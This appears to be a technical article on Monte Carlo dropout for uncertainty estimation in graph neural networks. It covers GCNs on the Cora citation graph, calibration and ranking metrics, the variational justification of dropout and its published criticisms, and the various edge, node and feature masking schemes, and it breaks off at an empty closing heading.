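# Monte Carlo dropout in graph neural networks: approximate Bayesian uncertainty and its cost at test time

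## Classifying nodes in a graph, and why confidence matters

Monte Carlo dropout estimates how uncertain a neural network's predictions are. Ordinary dropout randomly removes parts of a network during training. Monte Carlo dropout continues this after training, and the user runs the network several times on the same input to see how much the outputs vary. Graph neural networks are designed for data whose items are linked, such as molecules, social networks or papers that cite one another. These links complicate uncertainty estimates because an item's prediction depends partly on its neighbours.

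A standard example is Cora, a citation network of 2,708 scientific papers from seven subfields of AI, including neural networks, probabilistic methods and genetic algorithms. Each paper is a node, each citation is an edge, and each paper's subfield is its class. Every node also has 1,433 features that record which words occur in the paper. The task is to predict the subfields of unlabelled papers.

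A library that sorted its papers this way would want to know which ones a person should check. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) gives the example of a post office that sorts letters by zip code and hands the uncertain ones to a human. This works only if the letters marked uncertain are the ones the machine tends to get wrong.

### What the links contribute

Papers mostly cite papers in their own subfield, so connected nodes in a citation graph tend to belong to the same class. This tendency is called homophily, and its usual measure is the edge homophily ratio, the fraction of edges that join two nodes of the same class. The ratio is 0.81 for Cora. Some of that would arise by chance, and *Characterizing Graph Datasets for Node Classification* (2022) gives 0.77 after correcting for class sizes.

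A classifier can do fairly well using homophily alone. In *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016), label propagation, a simple algorithm that spreads known labels along the edges and ignores the words, correctly classifies 68.0% of Cora's test papers. A neural network that uses only the words gets 55.1%. The paper's own model, the graph convolutional network (GCN), uses both words and edges and gets 81.5%.

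A GCN can also do well without homophily. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Homophily a Necessity for Graph Neural Networks?*, describe a graph in which every edge joins a blue node to an orange one. Averaging over neighbours swaps the features of the two colours, so they stay as easy to tell apart as before. A GCN benefits when nodes of the same class have similar neighbourhoods and these differ from class to class. In their tests on Chameleon, a network of Wikipedia pages with a homophily ratio of only 0.23, a GCN reached 68.0% accuracy, while a neural network that ignored the links reached 48.1%.

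### The graph convolution

A GCN is a stack of layers, and each layer computes

H′ = σ(ÂHW).

H is a table with one row for each node. In the first layer it holds the word features, so for Cora it has 2,708 rows and 1,433 columns. W is a matrix of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Multiplying H by W shortens each node's row, to 16 numbers in Kipf and Welling's network. This step does not yet combine information from different nodes.

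The matrix Â represents the graph, with a row and a column for every node. Multiplying by it replaces each node's row with a weighted sum of that row and the rows of the node's neighbours. The weight between nodes i and j is 1/√(dᵢdⱼ) if they are neighbours or the same node, and zero otherwise. Here dᵢ is the number of i's neighbours plus one for i itself. The activation function σ then sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the others unchanged. The result, H′, is the next layer's input H.

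A paper with three neighbours has d = 4, so its own row gets a weight of 1/4. A neighbour with eight links has d = 9 and gets 1/√36, or about 0.17, while a neighbour with no other link has d = 2 and gets about 0.35. Each link to a widely cited paper therefore carries less weight than a link to a rarely cited one.

Kipf and Welling used two layers, so a paper's output depends on papers up to two steps away. The second layer produces seven scores for each node, one per subfield, and uses a softmax instead of σ to turn them into probabilities. The softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. For example, three scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Most papers call the largest probability the network's confidence.

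### Training on a few labels

Kipf and Welling trained on the labels of 20 papers from each subfield, 140 in all, or about 5% of the graph. They used another 500 labelled papers to choose settings such as the dropout rate. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which sums −log of the probability that the network assigns to the true class over the 140 training papers. Unlabelled papers still affect training, because Â mixes their words into the rows of their labelled neighbours. Training that combines a few labelled examples with many unlabelled ones in this way is called semi-supervised.

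It is also transductive, meaning that the test papers, with their words and citations, are already in the graph during training and only their labels are missing. In inductive work, the test nodes arrive later, as new papers do in a growing library, or belong to a different graph. Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec (2017), in *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs*, extended the GCN to this setting. This works because W has no entries for particular nodes, so a trained W can be used on any graph whose nodes have the same kind of features. *Machine Learning on Graphs* (2020) warns that what a GCN has learned may depend strongly on the graph used in training.

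Whether a test is transductive or inductive affects what it means for a node to be unfamiliar. In a transductive test, a paper from a subfield with no training labels may still have influenced the weights through labelled papers one or two steps away, whereas in an inductive test it has had no influence. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks*, name inductive work as a common source of differences between training and test data.

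### Dropout during training, and after it

Kipf and Welling's network for Cora has about 23,000 weights and only 140 labels to fit, so it could easily memorise its training papers and do badly on the rest. Dropout guards against this overfitting. *Dropout* (Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues, 2014) describes a version in which each training step draws a random mask of zeros and ones, and the zeros remove units from the network for that step. No unit can then depend on a particular other unit being present. A network with n units contains 2ⁿ such "thinned" networks, all sharing the same weights, and training samples a few of them.

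After training, one would ideally average the predictions of all the thinned networks, but there are too many to run for any n of interest. Srivastava and colleagues instead switch dropout off and run the full network once, after multiplying each unit's outgoing weights by the probability of keeping that unit. The next unit then receives the same input as it did on average in training. This takes a single run, and the same paper always gets the same prediction. Srivastava and colleagues, like Gal and Ghahramani, write p for the probability of keeping a unit, but below p is the dropout rate, the probability of removing it. The two are equal at the rate of 0.5 that Kipf and Welling use for Cora.

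Monte Carlo dropout changes only the last step. Dropout stays on at test time, and the user runs the trained network T times with a fresh mask each time. Each run, or pass, gives slightly different class probabilities for each node. Their average is the prediction, and their spread is a sign of uncertainty. Gal and Ghahramani, who justified the procedure as an approximation to Bayesian inference over the weights, point out that it leaves the model unchanged, so it works on networks already trained with dropout.

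### Two papers that are hard in different ways

Suppose we train the network on six of Cora's seven subfields, leaving out genetic algorithms. Two test papers are then hard to classify. One applies probabilistic methods to neural networks, and its words and citations point equally to both subfields. The other is about genetic algorithms.

The uncertainty about the first paper is aleatoric because it comes from ambiguity or noise in the data, and more labelled papers of the same kind would not remove it. The uncertainty about the second is epistemic, meaning that it comes from a lack of knowledge. A few dozen labelled papers on genetic algorithms would reduce it. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) is a general introduction to the distinction. *Graph Posterior Network* (Stadler, Charpentier and colleagues, 2021) sets out how both kinds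 of uncertainty should behave in graphs with homophily. Conflicting neighbours should raise a node's aleatoric uncertainty. A node without neighbours should be more uncertain if its features are unlike those in the training data, and an epistemically certain node should make its neighbours more certain.

The line between the two kinds of uncertainty is less firm than the example suggests. A reader with the full text of the first paper might identify its subfield at once, so its ambiguity is irreducible only when the evidence is limited to 1,433 word features and a list of citations. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) argues more generally that what counts as reducible depends heavily on what counts as knowledge. *Random-Set Graph Neural Networks* (Woodley and Tolloso, 2026) lists missing edges as a source of aleatoric uncertainty and poor knowledge of the graph's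 topology as a source of epistemic uncertainty, so a citation absent from the database could count as either. The distinction is still useful in practice because it separates papers that need a human decision from papers that call for more training data.

An ordinary softmax probability does not separate the two papers, and it can be very high for the second, which is on genetic algorithms and belongs to none of the six known subfields. The softmax divides a total probability of 1 among those six, with no option for "none of these", and the split depends only on the gaps between their scores. With two classes, a gap of 1 gives the leading class 73% and a gap of 5 gives it 99.3%. Training constrains these gaps for papers like the training papers, but largely not for others. Gal and Ghahramani illustrate this with a fitted curve that keeps rising beyond the last data point, so that the softmax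 assigns a distant input to one class with probability 1. The paper on genetic algorithms may share much of its vocabulary with papers on neural networks and cite several of them. Both raise its score for neural networks, and the training set had no papers on genetic algorithms that would have lowered it.

With Monte Carlo dropout, the difference may show up in the individual passes. For the paper between two topics, each pass should give each topic a probability of about half. For the unfamiliar paper, one mask might give 90% to neural networks and the next 80% to probabilistic methods. The averages for the two papers may still look alike. But if the same topic scores far above the others under nearly every mask, the passes will agree even if that topic is wrong.

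### Judging an uncertainty score

Confidence values are well calibrated if they match accuracy, so that 80% of predictions made with 80% confidence are correct. The expected calibration error sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it. In *Understanding and Mitigating Under-Confidence in GNNs from the Final Layer*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured an error of 13.47% for an ordinary GCN on Cora. Temperature scaling, which divides all scores by one constant before the softmax, reduced it to 4.88%, and their own adjustments to the last layer reduced it to 3.35%. The GCN was mostly under-confident: it was right more often than its probabilities implied. These tests contained only papers from subfields with training labels, so the GCN could still be overconfident on the paper about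 genetic algorithms.

Averaging over dropout passes does not by itself correct miscalibration. In early tests in *Are Graph Neural Networks Miscalibrated?* (Teixeira, Jalaian and Ribeiro, 2019), a GCN with Monte Carlo dropout had a calibration error of 4.12% on the citation network PubMed and 23.53% on another, CiteSeer. Temperature scaling then reduced the CiteSeer error to 5.22%. A single correction for the whole graph may not be enough either. *Enhance GNNs with Reliable Confidence Estimation via Adversarial Calibration Learning* (2025) reports that errors persist within groups of nodes, depending on their class, number of links and place in the graph.

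Calibration is not enough for the library. A network that is right 80% of the time and attaches 80% confidence to every paper has perfect calibration, and its confidence gives no hint of which papers to check. For that the score has to rank the papers, with the doubtful ones first. Consider six papers, two of which the network has misclassified:

| Paper | Uncertainty score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
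| A | 0.9 | wrong |
| B | 0.7 | right |
| C | 0.6 | wrong |
| D | 0.4 | right |
| E | 0.2 | right |
| F | 0.1 | right |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case, here a wrong prediction, has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. There are 2 × 4 = 8 pairs of a wrong and a right prediction. Paper A scores higher than all four right ones and C scores higher than three, so the AUROC is 7/8, or 87.5%. An uninformative score would get 50%. The same calculation works for out-of-distribution nodes, those unlike the training data. Papers from the left-out subfield become the positive cases and all others the negative ones. Wang and colleagues caution that the result of such a test depends on which test samples it includes.

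AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, measures how well the list works for someone who checks it from the top. Recall is the share of all errors found so far, and precision is the share of checked papers that turned out to be errors. The area is usually computed by averaging the precision each time a new error is found. The first error, paper A, is found on the first check, with a precision of 1/1, and the second, paper C, on the third, with a precision of 2/3, so the AUPR is about 83%. The chance level is the share of errors in the list, here 33%.

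The two measures diverge when errors are rare. If we replace each correctly classified paper in the table with ten that have the same score, the AUROC stays at 87.5%, because the proportion of correctly ordered pairs does not change. But the person now has to check ten correct papers between A and C, so precision at C falls to 2/12 and the AUPR drops to 58%, against a chance level of about 5%. An AUPR therefore means little without the error rate, and AUPRs from networks of different accuracy are not directly comparable.

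## Why random masks can stand in for a posterior

Ordinary training of the Cora network ends with a single setting of its roughly 23,000 weights. Only 140 papers are labeled for training, so many other settings would fit them about as well but classify the remaining papers differently. Bayesian inference keeps all these settings and gives each a probability. Gal and Ghahramani argued that the random masks of standard dropout already produce an approximate sample of these settings.

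### The posterior and a substitute for it

Bayesian inference starts from a prior p(W), a distribution that describes which weights are plausible before anyone has seen the labels. Bayes' rule turns it into the posterior:

p(W | Y) = p(Y | W) p(W) / p(Y).

Y stands for the known labels and W for all the network's weights. The likelihood p(Y | W) is the product of the probabilities that a network with weights W assigns to the true classes of the 140 training papers. Its negative logarithm is the cross-entropy loss.

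To make a prediction, one averages over the posterior. Suppose only two settings of the weights are possible, both are equally plausible beforehand, and their likelihoods are 0.02 and 0.01. Their posterior probabilities are then 2/3 and 1/3. If the first setting gives a new paper a 90% chance of being about neural networks and the second gives it 30%, the prediction is the weighted average, 70%.

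For real networks, the denominator p(Y) is hard to compute because it averages the likelihood over every possible setting of the weights. The integral has about 23,000 dimensions, and the activation functions and softmax rule out an exact formula. Even if each weight could take only two values, the sum would have 2²³⁰⁰⁰ terms.

Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution q and adjusts q until it is as close to the posterior as its form allows. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(q/posterior) over weights drawn from q. It is zero only if the two distributions are the same. Inserting Bayes' rule gives

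KL(q ‖ posterior) = −E_q[log p(Y | W)] + KL(q ‖ prior) + log p(Y),

where E_q means the average over weights drawn from q. The last term is unknown, but it is the same for every q. Minimising the first two terms therefore brings q closer to the posterior without anyone having to compute the posterior.

### Building q from masks

Gal and Ghahramani chose a q that imitates dropout. For each layer, let M be a matrix of ordinary adjustable numbers, and let z be a random vector with one entry for each row of M. Each entry is 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise. The layer's random weight matrix is

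W = diag(z)M,

which keeps the rows of M where z is 1 and sets the others to zero. A row holds all the outgoing weights of one unit, so a row of zeros has the same effect as removing that unit. The second layer of Kipf and Welling's network has 16 rows, which allows 2¹⁶ = 65,536 different matrices W. Training adjusts only M, so q has no more adjustable numbers than the ordinary network.

With this q, the first term of the objective is the cross-entropy loss averaged over all masks. The loss under one randomly drawn mask is an unbiased estimate of that average, so training does not need to cover every mask. Drawing a mask, computing the loss and adjusting the weights is one step of dropout training.

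### How the KL term becomes weight decay

The second term, KL(q ‖ prior), keeps q near the prior. Gal and Ghahramani use a Gaussian prior that gives each weight mean 0 and standard deviation 1/l, where l is the length-scale. A large l favours small weights and smooth functions.

The KL divergence between q and this prior is infinite, because q puts all its probability on a finite number of points and the prior gives zero probability to any single point. Gal and Ghahramani therefore replace each point with a very narrow Gaussian of width σ. A row of W is then close to the corresponding row m of M with probability 1 − p, and close to zero with probability p.

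The divergence from the prior now has two parts. The average of −log p(W) contributes l²/2 times the average squared length of the row. That average is (1 − p)‖m‖², because the row is zero the rest of the time. From this we subtract the entropy of q. If the two narrow Gaussians barely overlap, the entropy is that of the choice between them plus a number that depends only on σ. Adding up the K rows of a layer gives

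KL(q ‖ prior) ≈ l²(1 − p)/2 · ‖M‖² − K·H(p) + C(σ),

where ‖M‖² is the sum of the squared entries of M, and H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) is the entropy of one mask entry.

As σ goes to zero, C(σ) goes to infinity. Gal and Ghahramani answer that computers store numbers with limited precision. If σ is 10⁻³³, log σ is about −76, which is finite, and noise that small is effectively zero. Since C(σ) does not depend on M, it has no effect on training. *Concrete Dropout* (Gal, Hron and Kendall, 2017) instead makes the term finite with a prior that allows only a fine grid of values.

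With a fixed dropout rate, H(p) is constant too. Dividing the whole objective by the number of labels N leaves

average cross-entropy under random masks + λ‖M‖², with λ = (1 − p)l²/(2N).

The second part is ordinary weight decay, a penalty on large weights, so anyone who trains with dropout and weight decay is already minimising the variational objective. With 140 labels, p = 0.5 and l = 1, the formula gives λ ≈ 0.0018. Most people choose λ by trial and error, which implicitly sets the prior's length-scale.

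The result assumes that the prior is Gaussian and treats the weights as independent, that dropout precedes every weight matrix, and that the layers are wide or σ is small enough for the two Gaussians not to overlap. Kipf and Welling's hidden layer, with 16 units, is not wide, but with σ near 10⁻³³ the Gaussians would overlap only if a row of M were almost exactly zero. Gal and Ghahramani state the result for a deep Gaussian process, which is a stack of probability distributions over functions. They approximate it with a finite number of random units per layer, which gives a neural network with a Gaussian prior on its weights.

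### Averaging the passes

After training, q takes the place of the posterior in the prediction. For a node v and a class c,

p(c | v, Y) ≈ (1/T) Σₜ p(c | v, Wₜ),

where W₁ to W_T are the random weights of T passes. This is the average that Monte Carlo dropout already uses as its prediction. For numerical outputs, Gal and Ghahramani also derive a variance: the variance among the passes plus a constant for the noise in the data.

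This average uses T sampled masks in place of all masks, which introduces an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. It also uses q in place of the posterior, which introduces a second error that more passes do not reduce.

### What changes on a graph

Given the weights, the features and the citations, the probability of the training labels is still a product over the 140 labelled papers. Treating the masks as random weights is harder in a GCN. In an ordinary network, each input has its own mask, so we can read its output as the output of one random weight matrix W = diag(z)M. In a GCN, each node also has its own mask, but the convolution mixes the nodes. The scores for a paper with three neighbours combine four masked rows, its own and its neighbours', each with different units missing, so no single matrix diag(z)M would produce them. The masks also link predictions within a pass, because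 two papers that cite the same third paper both lose whatever its mask removes.

Hasanzadeh, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian Graph Neural Networks with Adaptive Connection Sampling*, solve this by moving the masks from the features into the weights. Their scheme, Graph DropConnect, gives each link from a node u to a node v its own mask z_vu, and dropout is a special case. Leaving out the constants in Â, a layer computes

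h′_v = σ(Σ_u (h_u diag(z_vu)) W) = σ(Σ_u h_u W_vu), with W_vu = diag(z_vu)W.

Here h_u is node u's row of features, and the sum runs over v and its neighbours. Both expressions give the same output, but in the second the features are complete and the randomness is in the weights, as Gal and Ghahramani's argument requires. W now has the role of M.

This requires a different model, in which the distribution q approximates a posterior over a separate weight matrix for every edge in every layer, counting each node's link to itself as an edge. On Cora, these self-links alone require 2,708 matrices in the first layer, with about 62 million entries in total. The prior treats the matrices as independent, and the weight-decay term in the KL divergence grows in proportion to the number of edges.

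This model has independent weights for each edge, so its posterior differs from the posterior over the shared weights of a GCN, and probably nobody would want it. If an edge is so far from every labelled paper that it has no influence on the training loss, the labels carry no information about its weights, and their exact posterior is just the prior. But q assigns that edge the same W as all the other edges, up to the random mask. A GCN is useful because of this sharing, which comes from the form of q rather than from Bayesian inference in this model.

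Hasanzadeh and colleagues conclude that any graph network that samples neighbours by random walk, such as Hamilton and colleagues' inductive method, approximates a Bayesian one if it averages over samples. So many methods qualify that the label "approximately Bayesian" gives little information about how good the approximation is. A simpler way to keep the original argument is to remove the same feature columns for every node in each pass, which standard dropout does not do. Then (H diag(z))M = H(diag(z)M), and one random matrix again serves the whole graph.

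### Does the divergence exist at all?

*On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Burt and colleagues, 2019) gives two conditions for a successful approximation. The chosen family of distributions must contain a good substitute for the posterior, and training must find it. Most objections to the Bayesian reading of dropout concern one of these conditions, but a more basic objection is that the quantity training is supposed to minimise may not exist.

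*Variational Bayesian dropout* (Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani, 2018) identified two separate faults. The better known one concerns Gaussian dropout, which multiplies units by Gaussian noise instead of removing them. Its Bayesian version uses a prior proportional to 1/|w| on each weight w. The area under this curve is infinite, so the prior is improper, meaning it is not a probability distribution. Hron and colleagues proved that the posterior is generally improper too, so q has no distribution to approximate. *Variational Bayesian Dropout with a Hierarchical Prior* (2018) proposes a different prior to fix this. Dropout with masks of zeros and ones has an ordinary Gaussian prior and does not have this problem.

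The other fault does affect it. Because q puts probability on points to which the prior gives zero probability, the KL divergence is undefined. The narrow Gaussians and the grid of allowed values both work around this, and Hron and colleagues made these repairs rigorous. The divergence grows without limit as the Gaussians become narrower or the grid finer, but after subtracting a suitable constant that does not depend on M, both repairs lead to the same finite quantity, which they call the quasi-KL divergence. For optimizing M, it is equivalent to Gal and Ghahramani's objective, so dropout training does not change.

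An ordinary variational objective gives a lower bound on log p(Y), which people use to choose the settings of the prior, but the quasi-KL objective gives no such bound. Hron and colleagues suggest that this may be why users of dropout have to find these settings by testing on validation data. They leave open whether minimising the quasi-KL objective leads to a sensible approximation of the posterior.

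### A fixed pattern of points

Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) argue in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* that it is not. If a model has two weights and training gives M = (3, 2), a separate mask for each weight makes the approximate posterior q consist of the four points (3, 2), (3, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 0). It has these four peaks even if the true posterior has only one. Gal and Ghahramani described the many peaks of q as a feature of the method. Le Folgoc and colleagues call them an artefact, because the data determine only M and the other peaks come from setting parts of M to zero.

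One test of dropout used a model with ten weights, whose exact posterior could be calculated. Dropout gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible models, and none of them was the true one, so the true model had probability zero under dropout's approximate posterior, q. The KL divergence from the exact posterior to q was infinite. It was 3.19 for a Gaussian approximation with independent weights and 0.84 for the most flexible Gaussian.

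The infinite value is a weaker objection than it seems, because any finite set of points gives the same result, including 1,024 independent draws from the exact posterior, which would give excellent predictions. A stronger objection is that points obtained by deleting units from one trained network have no particular reason to lie where the posterior is high. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), a textbook, also concludes that masks make the predictions more diverse but explore too little of the weight space to represent the posterior.

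### A spread that need not shrink

A posterior should narrow as data accumulate. Suppose we toss a coin of unknown bias and start with all biases equally plausible. After 10 heads and 10 tails, the posterior for the chance of heads has a standard deviation of 0.10. After 1,000 of each, it is 0.011.

With a fixed dropout rate p, the ratio of a weight's standard deviation to the size of its mean is the same whether thousands of labels constrain the weight or hardly any do. A weight that equals m with probability 1 − p and zero otherwise has mean (1 − p)m and standard deviation |m|√(p(1 − p)). The ratio is therefore √(p/(1 − p)), which is 1 at a rate of 0.5 and 1/3 at a rate of 0.1.

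Ian Osband raised this objection in 2016, and Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer stated it as a lemma in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018). If training minimises the average loss plus a fixed penalty, copying every data point a hundred times changes neither the average nor the trained weights. The spread between passes therefore stays the same, although a Bayesian would treat the copies as new observations and become more certain. Osband and colleagues concede that the lemma is somewhat contrived. Under Gal and Ghahramani's formula, the penalty λ would also fall as N grows, which can change M but not the ratio above.

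The main reply is to learn the dropout rate p from the data, as Gal and colleagues do in Concrete Dropout. The entropy term −K·H(p) then affects training, pulling p towards 0.5, where H(p) is largest. The cross-entropy loss, which masks make worse, pulls p towards zero, more strongly as the amount of data grows. Training cannot adjust p through masks of exact zeros and ones, because a small change in p usually leaves such a mask unchanged. Gal and colleagues therefore use masks whose entries vary smoothly with p and are nearly always close to 0 or 1.

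Gal and colleagues tested learned dropout rates on noisy points along a straight line. As the number of points rose from 10 to 10,000, the spread between passes shrank, and the learned rates fell from about 0.5 to between 0.2 and 0.4. The rates moved in the right direction but were still far from zero after 10,000 examples of a line with only two parameters. On nine standard regression datasets, Gal and colleagues ranked four methods by the probability they gave to the test data. Learned rates had an average rank of 2.44 after a final adjustment of the noise level, against 2.56 for hand-tuned dropout. A deep Gaussian process fitted by a different method came first, with 1.44. Osband and colleagues acknowledge that learned rates improve the approximation, but point out that nothing guarantees how fast it improves or how far it remains from exact inference.

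Hasanzadeh and colleagues similarly learn the dropout rates for graph networks, with a separate rate for each layer. They warn that the pull towards 0.5 may be undesirable when another rate would suit the data better.

*Dropout as a Structured Shrinkage Prior* (2018) replies differently, treating the masks as part of the prior rather than q. A prior does not change as data arrive, so a fixed rate is to be expected. Le Folgoc and colleagues offer a similar reading but see it as a weakness. If the masks come from the prior, Monte Carlo dropout draws them at test time from a distribution that the labels have never updated. Under this reading the theory stays consistent, but the spread between passes can no longer be taken to measure what the network has learned from its data.

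The size of the spread depends on a number the user picks. In *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, Verdoja and Kyrki (2020) cite earlier findings that the quality of the uncertainty estimates depends on such choices and that the estimates need calibration. This matters less for ranking papers, because multiplying every score by the same factor leaves the order unchanged. The order suffers only if the spread is too small for some papers compared with others.

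### Uncertainty between clusters of data

Foong and colleagues studied networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and dropout on the hidden units but not on the inputs. They proved that the variance of the output is a convex function of the input, so on a straight line between two inputs it never exceeds the larger of its values at the two ends. If the variance is low at two clusters of training data, it must also be low on the lines between them, even where there is no training data.

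The proof is short. The output is a sum over hidden units, and the masks are independent, so the variances add up:

Var[f(x)] = Σᵢ Var[wᵢ] · max(0, aᵢ(x))² + constant.

Here wᵢ is the random outgoing weight of hidden unit i, and aᵢ(x) is the unit's input, a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. The square of max(0, aᵢ) is zero on one side of a boundary and rises ever more steeply on the other, so it is convex, and so is any sum of such curves. This holds for any prior, dropout rate or training method. The argument also applies to the class scores of a two-layer GCN with masks only on its hidden units, because multiplying by Â produces weighted sums of the features.

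Exact Bayesian inference does not appear to have the same limitation. Using a network with 50 hidden units and two clusters of data, Foong and colleagues compared dropout with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method that serves as a reference for the exact posterior, and with the Gaussian process that such a network approaches as it becomes infinitely wide. Both reference methods gave much higher uncertainty between the clusters than near them, whereas dropout gave the same uncertainty in both places.

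Depth removes the limitation in principle. Foong and colleagues proved that with two hidden layers, some choice of M brings the mean and variance arbitrarily close to any continuous target. But this proves only that a suitable q exists. When they trained deeper networks in the usual way on small datasets with few features, similar failures could remain.

The theorem for deep networks also fails if dropout removes inputs, as standard GCN dropout does in the first layer. A mask may remove every feature in which two inputs differ, and the network must then give both the same output. If its usual predictions for the two inputs are far apart, at least one prediction must vary between passes, so the estimated uncertainty cannot be zero for both. This should rarely matter on Cora, because for two papers that differ in 30 words, the chance that a mask removes all 30 is about one in a billion at a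 dropout rate of 0.5.

Gal and Ghahramani's experiments show how much the uncertainty estimate can depend on the network. They trained networks with four or five hidden layers on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide, then used them to predict values far beyond the last measurement. With dropout switched off, the network predicted an implausible value and gave no indication of uncertainty. With Monte Carlo dropout, the prediction was still implausible, but it varied widely between passes. For a network with the tanh activation, which levels off for large inputs, the spread was so narrow that Gal and Ghahramani plotted it at eight times the standard deviation to make it visible. A possible reason, suggested by the variance formula, is that without this levelling off, the outputs of hidden units keep growing as the input moves further out, and the spread grows with them whether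 or not data are missing there.

### A comparison with Bayesian methods in 2025

Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik, in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation* (December 2025), tested dropout on problems where they knew the true answer. They compared the spread of predictions across dropout passes with the spread from a Gaussian process and from a Bayesian neural network whose weights they sampled from the posterior. The first problem was a wavy curve with one input. They trained on 15, 50 or 150 noisy points and left a gap without data in the middle. The dropout network had two hidden layers of 32 units, each with a dropout rate of 0.15.

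More data improved the fit of all three methods. Both reference methods became less certain inside the gap and beyond the ends of the data. Dropout's uncertainty was nearly constant across the range, and in places it was lower away from the data than near them. When Djupskås and colleagues raised the noise standard deviation from 0.05 to 0.2, the spread between passes grew everywhere but was still no wider in the gap than near the data. They saw the same pattern with two inputs, where the training data surrounded an empty region. The dropout network made large errors inside that region, but its variance did not increase there.

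These networks had two hidden layers and no dropout on the inputs, so Foong and colleagues' theorem implies that a suitable q exists for networks of this type if they have enough units. Training did not find one, which suggests that the second of the two conditions failed.

Djupskås and colleagues also repeated the training from different random starting weights. Each network still had a nearly constant spread, but predictions differed most between networks where data were missing. Pooling the predictions brought the spread much closer to the Bayesian references, and removing dropout brought it closer still. In this experiment, the useful signal came from training several networks, not from the masks. Training several networks takes several times as much computation as training one.

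The evidence is limited to regressions with one or two inputs, where gaps between data points are easy to create, whereas a Cora paper has 1,433 word features as well as its citations. The study kept the dropout rate fixed, so it does not test whether learned rates would answer the criticism. Its dropout and Bayesian networks also used different activation functions, which may explain part of the difference between their results. Djupskås and colleagues write that more experiments are needed before anyone can fully reject the method. Until then, they advise against interpreting the spread of its predictions as epistemic uncertainty without testing it on the specific task.

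## What is removed in each pass: features, nodes, edges or connections

Dropout can remove more kinds of things from a graph neural network than from an ordinary network. In a citation graph, for example, each pass can drop single words from papers (features), whole papers (nodes), citations (edges), or single words as they are passed along a particular citation (connections). Even with the same weights and dropout rate, the amount that predictions vary between passes can differ greatly depending on which of these is dropped.

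### Four kinds of mask

Standard dropout changes the GCN layer H′ = σ(ÂHW) to

H′ = σ(Â(Z ⊙ H)W).

The mask Z has the same shape as H, and ⊙ multiplies them entry by entry. Each entry of Z is 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise. In the first layer for Cora, each zero in Z deletes one word from one paper.

Node sampling removes all of a paper's features together:

H′ = σ(Â diag(z)HW).

Here the mask z has one entry for each paper, and removing a paper removes it for all its neighbours at once. Chen, Ma and Xiao introduced this scheme in 2018, under the name FastGCN, to reduce the computation needed to train on large graphs.

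DropEdge, which Rong and colleagues proposed soon afterwards, keeps the features and removes citations:

H′ = σ(norm(A ⊙ Z)HW).

The adjacency matrix A has a 1 where two papers are linked and a 0 elsewhere, and Z has one random entry for each edge. The function norm links each paper to itself and then computes the weights of Â from the remaining edges.

Graph DropConnect, the scheme of Hasanzadeh and colleagues, draws a separate set of missing edges for every pair of an input feature i and an output feature j:

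H′[:, j] = σ(Σᵢ norm(A ⊙ Zᵢⱼ) H[:, i] W[i, j]).

H[:, i], column i of H, holds feature i of every paper. A citation can therefore carry one word and block another in the same pass.

### How the other schemes follow from Graph DropConnect

If all output features share their masks, Zᵢⱼ becomes Zᵢ, and a single mask entry determines whether feature i of paper u reaches paper v. The other schemes require some of these entries to be equal. DropEdge uses the same entry for every feature, dropout uses the same entry for every receiving paper, and node sampling does both.

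| Scheme | What a mask entry depends on | Random numbers in Cora's first layer |
|---|---|---|
| Graph DropConnect, masks shared by output features | feature, sender and receiver | 19 million |
| Dropout | feature and sender | 3.9 million |
| DropEdge | sender and receiver | 5,278 |
| Node sampling | sender | 2,708 |
| Dropout on whole feature columns | feature | 1,433 |

The count for Graph DropConnect includes both directions of each citation and each paper's link to itself. The last row is the variant that removes the same features from every paper, so Gal and Ghahramani's argument still holds for it. *Stochastic Aggregation in Graph Neural Networks* (2021) describes all these schemes with one random array. It writes dropout in the column form shown in the last row, although standard GCN dropout gives each paper its own mask.

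The reduction is exact only if the mask multiplies the normalized matrix Â. In their equations, Hasanzadeh and colleagues normalize after applying the mask, so the remaining links gain weight when others are removed, and a node's link to itself is always kept. Neither happens with dropout. In their experiments, they applied the masks to the normalized matrix instead, and they report that this had a negligible effect on performance.

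Fang, Xiao and colleagues (2022) also aim to unify the random dropping methods with DropMessage, which removes individual entries of the messages that nodes send along edges. This is nearly the same as Graph DropConnect with masks shared across output features.

The schemes also differ in whether the layers share a mask. *Stochastic Aggregation in Graph Neural Networks* describes DropEdge with one mask for all layers, whereas *Effects of Random Edge-Dropping on Over-Squashing in Graph Neural Networks* (Singh, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes it with a fresh mask in each layer. A shared mask removes a citation for the whole pass, while fresh masks give the two layers different graphs.

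GraphSAGE, Hamilton and colleagues' inductive method, fits the same scheme because it samples neighbours, so averaging several runs with the sampling left on is a form of Monte Carlo dropout. Its masks resemble those of DropEdge, but each layer's mask depends on the previous one, because a random walk can continue only from nodes it has already reached. Hasanzadeh and colleagues did not learn the sampling rates for GraphSAGE because this dependence prevented them from applying their method directly.

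### Uncertainty about the weights or about the graph

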